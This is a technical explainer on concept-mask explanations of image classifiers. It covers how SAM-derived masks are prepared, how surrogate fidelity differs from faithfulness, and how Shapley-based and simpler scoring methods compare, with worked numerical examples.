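# Explaining image classifiers with segmented concept masks, and whether surrogate-based explanations stay faithful to the network

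## Background: classifiers, regions, concepts and faithfulness

An image classifier is a model that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "train", "Labrador" or "electric guitar". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from inspecting the parameters why a photograph got a particular label. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain predictions without inspecting the parameters. Some of these methods use a segmentation model, which divides an image into objects and their parts, and then score each region by how much it mattered to the prediction. The result might show a train on a black background. This explanation is easy to understand, but the classifier may not have relied on the train, and that is harder to check when the scores come from a surrogate, a model that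 imitates the classifier but takes less compute to run.

### From pixels to probabilities

The target network is the trained classifier to be explained. Its input is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, which its many layers convert into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier in this research, the list has 2,048 entries. The network learns these features during training, and no person assigns them meanings.

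The final layer is much simpler. For each class it multiplies every feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. With h for the feature vector, and wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and constant of class i:

yᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

The result yᵢ is the logit, the raw score of class i, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

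pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Hiding part of an image can therefore lower every logit by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged, so anyone explaining a prediction has to choose whether to explain the logits or the probabilities. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, find a drawback in each. Logits have no common scale, so an error of 2 may be large in one network and small in another. Probabilities have a common scale, but softmax makes those of unlikely classes so small that serious mistakes about them barely affect the measured error.

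### Explaining one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that help a person understand how the parts of the input relate to the output. One of its examples is a photograph containing a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception classifier gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. An explanation would help a person understand why the network ranked "electric guitar" first when the guitar is acoustic.

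A pixel heatmap would assign each pixel a number, often based on how much the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The viewer sees scattered bright points, perhaps along the strings and around the dog's face, and has to work out what they mean. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such a map shows a location but not what the network does with the pixels there. Rudin prints two maps for the same picture of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

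A superpixel is a coarser unit than a pixel. It is a small patch of neighbouring pixels that an algorithm groups by local similarity, such as colour, without regard to what the patch depicts. Ribeiro and colleagues' method uses *Quick-Shift* as its default algorithm, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). When Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to the guitar image, the superpixels that counted towards "electric guitar" lay on the fretboard. This makes the mistake understandable, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard. But superpixel borders follow colour, so one superpixel can cover parts of both a brown dog and a brown guitar, while the guitar's body can be split across several.

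A concept mask is a region from a segmentation model, treated as one unit that can be visible or hidden. For this photograph, the masks might be the dog, the guitar and the wall behind them, and the explanation would be three scores. This is the easiest of the three forms to read, but if the segmentation model returns the whole guitar as one mask, the explanation can't score the fretboard separately. The masks limit what an explanation can express, and some causes can't be expressed as regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" because of a tint spread over the entire image. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports a related weakness in a method built on segmentation masks, which finds concepts such as "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military versus commercial aircraft.

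### From superpixels to SAM, and two meanings of "concept"

The units have become larger and more meaningful. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) greyed out random sets of superpixels and fitted a simple model to the network's responses. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which takes segments from many photographs of one class and clusters the similar ones, so that tyres from many pictures of police vans form a single concept. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) replaced superpixels with masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model that Meta had released that year. Its method, EAC, works on one image at a time. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HU-MCD, which combines SAM masks with clustering. *SAM 3* (2025) describes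 a newer segmentation model that finds regions from a text phrase or an example image.

The meaning of "concept" differs between methods. In EAC, a concept is a region of one image. EAC does not link the mask of a train in one photograph to the mask of a train in another, and the masks are unlabeled, so the viewer supplies the word "train". In ACE and HU-MCD, a concept is a pattern that recurs across many images, and the method has to establish that the instances belong together. Grobrügge and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their work with an earlier method that uses only regions of single images.

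Claims about a class need different evidence from claims about a single image. For the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues found that the players' jerseys mattered more to the network than the ball did. They then looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. No explanation of a single photograph could establish this finding about the class. The finding also does not explain why the network labelled a particular photograph as it did, since that photograph might show a ball and no jersey.

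The two kinds of concept are also found in different places. A pattern shared across images usually corresponds to one or more directions among the network's internal features, so researchers can compare it with the final layer's arithmetic. A region is part of the image itself, and the natural test is to hide its pixels. Results for one kind of method therefore do not automatically apply to the other. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many visually compelling concept explanations are unfaithful, but they did not test EAC, and all seven methods in their benchmark, including HU-MCD, look for shared patterns.

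### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

Scoring masks takes many runs of a network, each showing a different coalition, which is a subset of the masks left visible while the rest are hidden. There are 2ⁿ coalitions of n masks, or about a thousand for ten masks and over a million for twenty. To reduce this computation, some methods explain a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the target network. For concept masks, the surrogate's input is a row of ones and zeros marking each mask as visible or hidden. LIME's surrogate is a weighted sum of that row, while EAC's is a small network, newly trained for each image, that ends in the target network's own final layer.

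Surrogate fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target network's outputs on the same inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes the last part of that definition explicit. With f for the target, g for the surrogate and μ for a stated distribution of test inputs, the disagreement is

D = average of (g(X) − f(X))², for X drawn from μ

and it has no value until someone has stated μ. Burger shows how much this can matter with a small classifier on two-dimensional synthetic data and 50 separate surrogates, each fitted around one point near the classifier's decision boundary. Mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of the points, and 0.1094 close to them. With Burger's sampling only about 4% of the test inputs fall that close, so the poor fit at the very place of interest hardly moves the average. Image explanations run the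 same risk. A surrogate can do well on a typical coalition, with half the masks hidden, and badly on the nearly complete image that people care about. Nor is fidelity accuracy about the world: a surrogate that copies the network's mistakes has high fidelity.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the target network uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as accuracy about the model's reasoning process and treat matching outputs as one way of testing for it. Kumar and Ahuja instead measure faithfulness as the average distance between the network's output and the output that a surrogate reconstructs from the explanation, which is a form of output agreement. A method can therefore score well on "faithfulness" in one paper for agreement that another paper would count only as fidelity.

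When a method uses a surrogate, there are three things to check:

1. Does the surrogate match the network? One can run both on the same coalitions and compare.
2. Does the explanation match the surrogate? For a weighted sum the weights are the explanation, so there is little room for error unless the method drops some of them. EAC estimates each mask's Shapley value, its average effect over all orders of revealing the masks, from a random sample of coalitions, and sampling brings its own error.
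3. Does the explanation match the network? This is what the user wants to know.

Rudin argues that the answer to the last question does not follow from the answers to the other two, because a model can reproduce another's predictions almost perfectly from different inputs. For example, suppose a program predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could match the program closely and yield the false explanation that the program predicts a person's arrest because the person is black. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, show that high-fidelity explanations can also fail to reflect biases that a model does have, leading domain experts to trust it.

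The worry has some empirical support, though from language models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven of them on yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted the text one sentence at a time to see which sentences affected each model's answer. For the median pair, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, compared with 45% for the effects of deleting a sentence. Part of that gap comes from models agreeing on the right answer, and it narrowed or reversed when the researchers allowed for this. The results show that two models can agree on outputs while differing in their reasons, but they are little evidence of how often this happens with a fitted surrogate, because none of the eleven was trained to imitate another.

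Rudin's argument has less force against surrogates fitted to concept masks. Race and criminal history go together in the records, and collecting more records of the same kind would not separate them. With masks, random coalitions hide the dog in some runs and the snow in others, so the surrogate can learn their separate effects from the network's outputs. A surrogate that matched the network on every coalition would give every mask exactly the same score as the network would, since the scores depend only on those outputs. Actual surrogates match only approximately, on a sample of coalitions, and Sun and colleagues say that the discrepancy may lower faithfulness.

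### Readable and faithful

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. If a segmentation-based method explained one of these "wolf" predictions with a crisp cut-out of the animal, the explanation would be wrong because the animal made no difference to the prediction, even though the picture would be easy to understand and most people would approve of it.

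The outlines in such a picture are crisp because a segmentation model drew them. That model has no access to the classifier and would draw the same outline around the husky if the classifier's weights were random, so the crispness is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Only the choice of which mask to highlight carries information about the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about pixel heatmaps. It shows that an edge detector, which depends on neither the network nor its training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of some popular explanation methods.

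Sun and colleagues sometimes conflate faithfulness with understandability. They show a photograph in which EAC highlights a whole train while rival methods return scattered pixels or fragments, and they say this illustrates EAC's superiority in both. It illustrates only understandability, because the cut-out train would look just as convincing if the network had relied on the tracks.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that people cannot tell whether an unexpected heatmap comes from a faulty explanation or a faulty model. For the wolf classifier, a faithful explanation shows a patch of snow without the animal, and a viewer who judged it by appearance would reject it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because anyone who already knew how the model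 reasoned would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since each one is an approximation. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

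## How segmentation models turn an image into concept masks

Meta built SAM to outline whatever a user points at, so its raw masks need processing before an explanation method can score them. An average photograph yields about a hundred masks. Many are nested inside others, and some pixels belong to no mask. Explanation methods handle these overlaps and gaps differently, which affects which parts of a photograph can get credit for a prediction.

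### From a grid of points to a hundred masks

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes SAM as having three parts. A large image encoder converts the image into a grid of features. A prompt encoder converts the user's prompt, such as a click or a box, into features of the same kind. A small mask decoder combines the two and returns a mask. The image encoder runs once per image, and each further prompt takes less than 1% of the image encoder's computation, so a program can try many prompts on the same image.

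A click on a shirt may refer to the shirt or the person wearing it. A model limited to one mask would learn to average the possibilities and return a mask that fits neither. SAM therefore returns three masks for each point. During training, only the best of the three counts towards the error, so the other two are not penalised for covering something different. Mintun and colleagues chose three because nested objects rarely go deeper than whole, part and subpart. SAM also scores each mask by estimating its intersection over union (IoU) with the true object, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

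To segment a whole photograph without a user, a program prompts SAM with a regular grid of 32 by 32 points. That makes 1,024 points and up to 3,072 candidate masks, far more than anyone needs. The supplement to *Segment Anything* (2023) gives the filters that Meta applied when it built its dataset of 1.1 billion masks:

1. Discard a mask if SAM's own estimate of its IoU is below 88%.
2. Discard a mask if its outline is unstable. SAM gives every pixel a score, and the mask consists of the pixels that score above 0. If cut-offs of −1 and +1 produce two masks with an IoU below 95%, the outline depends too much on the cut-off.
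3. Discard a mask that covers 95% or more of the image.
4. When the bounding boxes of two masks have an IoU above 0.7, treat the masks as duplicates and keep one.

Meta also ran smaller grids on 20 zoomed-in crops of each photograph to find small objects, then removed specks and filled holes smaller than 100 pixels.

This procedure produces overlapping masks because a point on the shirt produces masks for both the shirt and the person, and the duplicate filter removes one only if their boxes nearly coincide. When one box lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. The filter therefore keeps a part unless its box fills more than 70% of the box around the whole, and a shirt's box is rarely close to that large.

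The masks leave gaps because the procedure does not require them to cover every pixel. Fog or a soft shadow has no firm edge, so a mask of it is likely to fail the stability filter. Small objects can also fall between the grid points. SAM scales the longer side of a photograph to 1,024 pixels, which puts neighbouring points 32 pixels apart unless the program adds crops.

### Overlaps, gaps and specks

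EAC uses SAM's masks unmodified. Sun and colleagues define the concepts of an image as the set of instances that SAM returns for it. This is simple, but masks can overlap, so it is unclear whether a shirt's pixels should be visible when a coalition includes the shirt and excludes the person wearing it. A program could show every pixel in at least one included mask, or hide every pixel in at least one excluded mask. In Sun and colleagues' definition, the network receives an image with only the coalition's concepts in it. This fits the first rule better, but the definition does not mention overlaps.

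Both rules give misleading scores when masks overlap. Suppose a network outputs 1 when the shirt is visible and 0 when it is hidden. If one visible mask is enough to show a pixel, either the person mask or the shirt mask reveals the shirt on its own. If one hidden mask is enough to hide a pixel, both masks must be visible to reveal the shirt. In both cases, averaging over the two orders in which the masks can be revealed gives each mask a Shapley value of ½. The person gets half the credit, although the face and arms made no difference. If the network relied only on a logo on the shirt, the logo, the shirt and the person would get a third each.

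Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, avoid this by making sure that no two units overlap. Their method, DSEG-LIME, replaces the superpixels in LIME with SAM masks, which it prepares in four steps:

1. Drop every mask of fewer than 500 pixels.
2. For each pair of masks, compute what share of one lies inside the other. For masks s₁ and s₂ this is |s₁ ∩ s₂| / |s₂|, where the bars count pixels. If a shirt of 3,000 pixels lies within a person of 10,000, the share is 1 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, which shows that the person contains the shirt. When the share passes a threshold, the smaller mask becomes a branch of the larger one in a tree.
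3. Keep only the masks at the top of the tree, so the person stays and the shirt goes.
4. Assign each remaining gap to the nearest mask.

The resulting segments cover the whole photograph without overlapping, and the 100 test images had about 21 segments each on average. LIME then scores the segments as it would score superpixels. Users who want more detail can request a second round, in which DSEG-LIME splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts and scores again. For a photograph of an airliner, the first round picked out the aircraft and the second picked out its fuselage. For a banana, both rounds gave the same explanation because SAM had found no parts to split it into.

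Each step has a drawback. Knab and colleagues varied the size limit from 100 to 2,000 pixels and found that higher limits left fewer segments but more empty space, so they chose 500 as a compromise. They also acknowledge that filling the gaps makes the concepts less distinct. If SAM misses the shadow under a car, for example, the shadow's pixels may join the car's segment, and any effect they have on the network will be attributed to the car. The second round can also miss relevant parts, since it splits only the segments that scored well in the first. A person whose shirt raises the class score and whose face lowers it by the same amount could score close to zero, so neither part would appear.

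Unlike DSEG-LIME, which removes masks, Any Segment Explanation (ASE) adds them. *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, Hasić's 2025 summary of doctoral research, describes how ASE pools the masks from SAM and its successor SAM 2, then puts all the unsegmented pixels into one extra mask, the residual. One model may segment an object that the other misses, and the residual ensures that every pixel belongs to a mask ASE can score. Pooling two models must produce many near-duplicates, but these do less harm than in EAC because ASE reveals and hides each mask separately and so never divides credit among them.

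The residual represents gaps more accurately than assigning them to a neighbouring mask would, but it is hard to interpret. It might contain sky, a shadow and a fence that both models missed, so a high score would show that something outside the segmented objects influenced the network, but not which thing.

### The same concept in many images

ACE and HU-MCD look for concepts that recur across a class, so they have to match regions from different photographs. ACE, the older of the two, used superpixels. It cropped each one, filled the surroundings with an average colour, enlarged the patch to the network's input size, and ran it through the network to get a feature vector for clustering.

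Grobrügge and colleagues object that cropping and enlarging a patch distorts its proportions and erases its scale, so a distant wheel and a close one reach the network at the same size. The fill adds noise. ACE also discards patches and clusters that look like outliers, without measuring how much information this removes.

HU-MCD uses SAM to segment 400 photographs of each class, taking the finest available division of each photograph and keeping only masks that cover at least 1% of the image. DSEG-LIME instead sets a fixed minimum of 500 pixels. That is also about 1% of a 224 by 224 image, a common input size for classifiers, but only 0.05% of a 1,000 by 1,000 image, where DSEG-LIME would keep details that HU-MCD drops.

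HU-MCD then computes the network's features for each mask without moving or enlarging the region. It passes the mask through the network's layers along with the image, and at each layer it discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. This technique normally pads the edge of a region with averaged colours, but SAM's outlines are so tight that the padding would smooth away the shape of a car tyre, for example. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore give the first layer a narrow strip of the real image around the mask. For a large background mask, that strip could reveal the outline of the object in front of it, so HU-MCD first shrinks any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image.

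The last step is clustering. HU-MCD groups masks whose feature vectors lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, meaning that mixtures of the same few directions can produce all of them. It sets the number of groups to the average number of masks per image, where ACE used a fixed 25. Among the groups for the class "tailed frog" was one of human hands. A person who listed the parts of a frog would never have included hands, and finding them is a good argument for letting the masks and the network's features determine the concepts. (HU-MCD separately calculates how much each group contributes to the logit.)

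Similarity here depends on the network, so a group can look like a jumble to a person. Grobrügge and colleagues suggest that SAM may have drawn a bad mask, the clustering may have gone wrong, or the network may treat things as similar that people see as different. Only the last would be a discovery about the network, and a person can't tell which reason applies by looking at the group. They report that such groups were infrequent in their user study, which covered ten classes of everyday animals and vehicles.

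### When SAM misses the region

All of this depends on SAM finding the relevant region. Knab and colleagues show a photograph of a hermit crab that is barely visible against sand. SAM could not separate the crab from its surroundings, so DSEG-LIME treated the whole picture as a single segment, which explains nothing. An ordinary superpixel algorithm at least divided the picture into several segments for LIME to compare.

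The problem is more serious when SAM performs poorly on a whole type of image. Sun and colleagues warn that EAC works best on the kinds of image that SAM handles well, and that badly identified concepts can weaken its explanations. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, found this problem with breast ultrasound, where tumours are grey shapes with soft edges on a grey background. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the public BUSI dataset, which has 780 images labelled normal, benign or malignant, and the private FG-US-B dataset, which has 1,016 images with seven biopsy-based diagnoses. When they applied EAC with ordinary SAM, some of its explanations showed almost the entire scan and others showed a few meaningless specks.

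The Lesion Concept Explainer (LCE) replaces SAM with SAM-Med2D, an existing version fine-tuned on a very large collection of medical images. It also replaces the uniform grid of points with prompts that come from the classifier. Some are points from a Grad-CAM heatmap, which uses the classifier's gradients to estimate where the evidence for a class lies. Others are boxes around superpixels from LIME. If two of the resulting masks overlap by more than 90%, LCE discards the smaller. Few masks remain, so LCE can calculate Shapley values directly on the classifier, without a surrogate.

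Measuring the improvement was awkward. Kong and colleagues used the insertion test, which reveals regions in order of claimed importance and tracks the network's confidence, and the deletion test, which hides them in the same order. EAC scored 0.87 for insertion on BUSI and LCE only 0.76, where higher is better. But an explanation that consists of nearly the whole scan is bound to restore the prediction. They therefore introduced a score that penalises size, with Pₛ for the average number of pixels shown during the test and Pₒ for the number in the image:

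Effect Score = (1 − Pₛ/Pₒ) × (Insertion + 1 − Deletion) / 2

| Source of the masks | BUSI | FG-US-B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAM (as in EAC) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SAM-Med2D without guidance | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| SAM-Med2D guided by Grad-CAM and LIME (LCE) | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Medical training and guidance from the classifier each account for about half of LCE's gain over EAC. In the score, that gain comes almost entirely from LCE's explanations being much smaller. Without the size factor, EAC would score 0.66 on BUSI and LCE 0.64, and on FG-US-B they would score 0.67 and 0.63. The two methods' explanations therefore have about the same effect on the network. Smaller explanations are an improvement, since one that highlights everything is useless, but this doesn't mean that LCE finds regions that matter more.

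Five experienced sonographers also ranked LCE's explanations against those of six other methods, which did not include EAC. LCE came first most often on both datasets. The sonographers knew the correct diagnosis and favoured regions that contributed to it, so their ranking is evidence that LCE outlines what a doctor would look at, but not that the classifier used those regions.

### Asking for a region by name

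SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, can take a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and return a separate mask for every matching object in the image, whereas a click in earlier versions selects one object. It can also work from an example, so a box around one dog returns masks for all the dogs.

The model has to avoid finding buses in pictures that have none. *SAM 3* explains that the model separately estimates the chance that the phrase applies to anything in the image and the chance that each candidate region matches the phrase if it does. It multiplies the two to get the region's final score. If an image has a 10% chance of containing a bus, and a region has a 90% chance of matching if it does, the region scores 0.09. Meta trained the model on about 4 million distinct phrases, including many "hard negatives", which are plausible phrases for things not in the picture.

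Prompting a segmentation model with a phrase could solve two problems for explanation methods. The masks would come with names, and the same phrase would link regions across photographs without any clustering. Someone who suspected a wolf classifier of relying on snow could segment "snow" in every picture and score those regions. The drawback is that somebody has to think of the phrase. A grid of points can turn up human hands in photographs of frogs, which a list of frog parts would miss. Phrases can also be ambiguous. *SAM 3* mentions that "mouse" may be an animal or a device, and that people disagree about whether "mirror" includes the frame. If a classifier responded to the frame but not the glass, the score for "mirror" would depend on whether SAM 3 included the frame in the mask.

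Explanation methods that use SAM 3 are still hard to find, and EAC, DSEG-LIME, ASE and HU-MCD all predate it. Researchers have started to adapt SAM 3 for segmentation in specialised fields. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) switches off the video-tracking components and uses concept prompts to outline tumours. Such a tool could supply masks to a method like LCE, though it does not explain classifiers itself.

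### What has no mask

A more basic objection to all methods that start from a segmentation model is that this model, not the classifier, determines what can appear in the explanation. SAM learned its outlines partly from professional annotators, who labelled the contents of each photograph in order of prominence. Mintun and colleagues suggested that the annotators label things they could name or describe. A classifier is not limited to such things. It learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, which may be a texture, a colour, the lighting or how two objects relate to each other.

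Masks capture texture and colour only together with an object's other properties. Hiding a zebra removes its stripes, shape and colours at once, so we can't tell from the score which of them mattered. The modifiers that SAM 3 accepts don't help, because the phrase "red apple" selects the pixels of a red apple, and hiding them removes the apple along with its redness. Lighting is even harder to capture, because it extends over the whole image and SAM's filters discard any mask that covers 95% of the image or more.

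Shapley values for individual concepts don't show whether a network relies on their combination or on each one separately. If one network outputs 1 only when both a horse and a rider are visible, and another adds ½ for each regardless of the other, the horse and the rider get Shapley values of ½ in both cases. Hiding and revealing masks also doesn't move them, so no coalition can test whether the output depends on the rider being on the horse rather than beside it.

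Part of this objection applies to any method that hides regions. Superpixels handle lighting and relations no better than concept masks do. They have some advantage with texture, because a small patch of stripes contains little else, but finer masks can have the same advantage. Knab and colleagues used DSEG-LIME to explain a classifier's top prediction of "zebra", with a probability of 17%, for a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra. The first round highlighted the whole animal. The second highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes, which is a much better clue to the mistake. It could isolate those areas because SAM happened to have separate masks for them.

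The classifier's own features can help to group or guide the masks. HU-MCD uses them for grouping, so if a network represents striped fabric and striped fur similarly, their masks can end up in one group, and a viewer may notice that both are striped. HU-MCD also calculates how much of the logit its concepts leave unexplained, which can reveal that a concept is missing. But it can only group regions that SAM has already drawn. LCE uses the classifier earlier, to choose where to prompt SAM-Med2D, but SAM-Med2D still draws the outline. If the classifier responded to the texture of the tissue around a tumour, LCE might well return the tumour instead.

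CE-FAM (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) does without a segmentation model. It takes regions from the classifier's activation maps, which show how strongly each learned feature responds at each place in the image. To attach words to these regions, it trains a small branch network that converts the classifier's features into the format of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The branch can then score the image for any word, such as "red" or "wood". The gradients of that score show which activation maps it depends on, and a weighted sum of those maps gives the region. To measure how much the concept contributes to the prediction, CE-FAM suppresses the most relevant features one at a time and records the drop in the class probability.

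CE-FAM can therefore name colours and materials, for which SAM has no masks, but its regions are much vaguer. Kuroki and Yamasaki tested them on a ResNet-50 by measuring the share of a map's total weight that falls inside the correct region, as annotated by humans. The share was 23% for objects, 17% for colours, 15% for materials and 7% for parts, which are small and so hard to locate. The best rival method, CLIP-Dissect, scored 20%, 16%, 17% and 6% respectively.

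CE-FAM also replaces one outside vocabulary with another, since its concepts must be words that CLIP can match to images. The branch network learns to detect what CLIP detects, and it may detect "red" from features that the classifier uses for something else. Suppressing those features would still lower the class probability, and CE-FAM would attribute the drop to "red".

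## Scoring masks by running the original network

A program can score concept masks by running the target network instead of a surrogate, if there is enough compute for the runs. The number of runs depends on how many combinations of masks the method tests. Testing only a few relies on the assumption that the rest would not have changed the scores much.

### Coalitions and Shapley values

In EAC, Sun and colleagues run the network with only the masks in a coalition S visible. They define the coalition's value, u(S), as the probability the network then assigns to the class it predicted for the whole photograph. If that class was "dog", u(S) is the probability of "dog" even when another class scores higher. The value also depends on the baseline fill that replaces the hidden masks.

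When mask i joins a coalition S, the value changes by u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S). The Shapley value averages these changes over all the coalitions that i could join. For n masks it is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ (1 / C(n−1, k)) Σ_S [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

Here k runs from 0 to n−1, the inner sum covers every coalition of k masks that leaves out mask i, and C(n−1, k) is the number of those coalitions. The formula averages within each coalition size and then across sizes, so every size gets the same weight. With twenty masks, the single empty coalition counts as much as all 92,378 coalitions of nine masks together. Averaging mask i's contribution over random orders of revealing the masks gives the same result, because mask i is equally likely to appear in any position.

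The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties that single it out. For example, the shares add up to the whole payoff, and a player who never changes the result gets nothing.

### A dog's head and body

Suppose a photograph has two masks, a dog's head and its body, and the network gives these probabilities for "dog":

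| Visible masks | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Head only | 0.90 |
| Body only | 0.90 |
| Head and body | 0.95 |

If the head appears first, it adds 0.90 to the probability and the body then adds 0.05. If the body appears first, it adds 0.90 and the head then adds 0.05. The head and the body therefore each have a Shapley value of (0.90 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.475. Yet hiding only the head lowers the probability by just 0.05, from 0.95 to 0.90.

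All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.90 is the effect of the head by itself, which is almost enough for the full probability of 0.95. The 0.05 is what the head adds when the body is already visible. The 0.475 is the head's share of the credit for the full 0.95 if both orders count equally, but showing or hiding the head never changes the probability by that amount. Someone who read it as the effect of covering the head in the full image would overestimate that effect by a factor of more than nine.

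Shapley values also don't reliably identify the smallest set of regions that produces the prediction. Here, head and body tie for first place, although either alone would produce the prediction. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, 2024) addresses this problem directly with MoXI, a method that looks for a group of pixels that together give a confident prediction. It considers both what each pixel adds and how pixels interact. The computation for this narrower task grows with the square of the number of pixels instead of exponentially.

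### Testing only the extremes

ASE asks the two simpler questions and adds the answers. *Understanding Image Classification Prediction with Any Segment Explanation* (Hasić and Krivic, 2025) is the full paper on the method, and Hasić's summary gives the rule. The program shows one mask on an otherwise blank image and records the gain in probability. It then hides that mask in the full photograph and records the loss. With N for the set of all masks, the score is

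sᵢ = [u({i}) − u(∅)] + [u(N) − u(N without i)]

The mask with the highest score becomes the explanation.

Both brackets also occur in the Shapley formula. The gain is the term for k = 0, where mask i is added to an empty coalition, and the loss is the term for k = n−1, where it is added to all the others. ASE uses only these two coalition sizes. With two masks, they are the only sizes, so the dog's head scores 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, twice its Shapley value. With twenty masks, they carry only a tenth of the weight in the Shapley average.

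(The match is exact only when masks don't overlap. ASE hides every pixel of a mask, including pixels that other masks share, whereas a coalition of all the other masks may leave the shared pixels visible.)

The skipped coalitions can matter a great deal. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least two of a dog's head, body and tail are visible, and 0 otherwise. Showing only the head leaves the output at 0, and hiding only the head from the full photograph leaves it at 1, because the body and tail are still visible. The same is true of the body and the tail, so ASE gives all three parts a score of 0, the same as the sky behind the dog. The Shapley values are ⅓ for each part of the dog and 0 for the sky. Real networks are less tidy, but they often need only some of the available evidence for a class.

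Adding the gain to the loss also discards information. A score of 0.95 can come from a mask that is nearly sufficient but hardly needed, like the head, or from one with a gain of 0.45 and a loss of 0.50. ASE could report both numbers separately without further computation. The sum also favours large masks, because a mask that covers most of the photograph will usually have both a large gain and a large loss.

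In return, ASE is fast. It needs two runs of the network per mask, plus one each for the full photograph and the blank image, so twenty masks take 42 runs. Hasić reports an average of 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 60 seconds for EAC with its surrogate.

### Is 24 hours per image believable?

Exact Shapley values for all the masks together need one run for each coalition, or 1,024 runs for ten masks and 1,048,576 for twenty. EAC avoids the full count with a Monte Carlo estimate, which draws K random coalitions for mask i and averages the changes:

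φ̂ᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ [u(Sⱼ ∪ {i}) − u(Sⱼ)]

Sun and colleagues' formula doesn't specify how to draw the coalitions, which affects what the average estimates. To estimate a Shapley value, a program has to pick the coalition's size first, with every size equally likely, and then fill it with randomly chosen masks. If it tossed a coin for each mask instead, about 94% of the coalitions in a twenty-mask image would contain between 6 and 13 of the other 19 masks, and the very small and very large coalitions that ASE relies on would almost never come up.

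The typical error of the estimate is σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. For the dog's head the changes are 0.90 and 0.05, equally often, so σ is 0.425:

| Samples per mask (K) | Typical error for the head's 0.475 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 0.019 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Using a hundred times as many samples cuts the error by a factor of ten. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 samples in all their experiments. They report that explaining one image with that many samples took more than 24 hours on the original network, and conclude that a surrogate is necessary. EAC's surrogate scheme, PIE, took about four minutes.

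If 50,000 were the total number of runs, 24 hours would mean 1.7 seconds per run, which is far too slow. ASE processes a whole image in 1.6 seconds, so even if its images had only twenty masks, each run would take at most 37 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues' hardware may have been slower, since EAC took them about four times as long as it took Hasić. But even at four times 37 milliseconds per run, 50,000 runs would take about two hours.

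The 24-hour figure makes sense if 50,000 is the number of samples for each mask, which is how the paper's formula defines K. Each sample needs two runs, one with the mask and one without, so an image with twenty masks needs 2 million runs and an image with a hundred needs 10 million. Finishing in 24 hours would mean 43 or 9 milliseconds per run, which are both plausible speeds.

On this reading, though, the procedure used far more runs than it needed. An image with twenty masks has only about a million coalitions, so running each one once would have given exact values with half as many runs. Sampling whole orders takes even fewer. If a program reveals the masks one at a time, a single pass gives a change for every mask, because each run serves as the "after" for one mask and the "before" for the next. With 500 random orders, twenty masks take about 9,500 runs and a hundred masks about 50,000.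 At the speeds implied by the 24 hours, either would take roughly seven minutes, with a typical error of about 0.02 for a mask like the dog's head.

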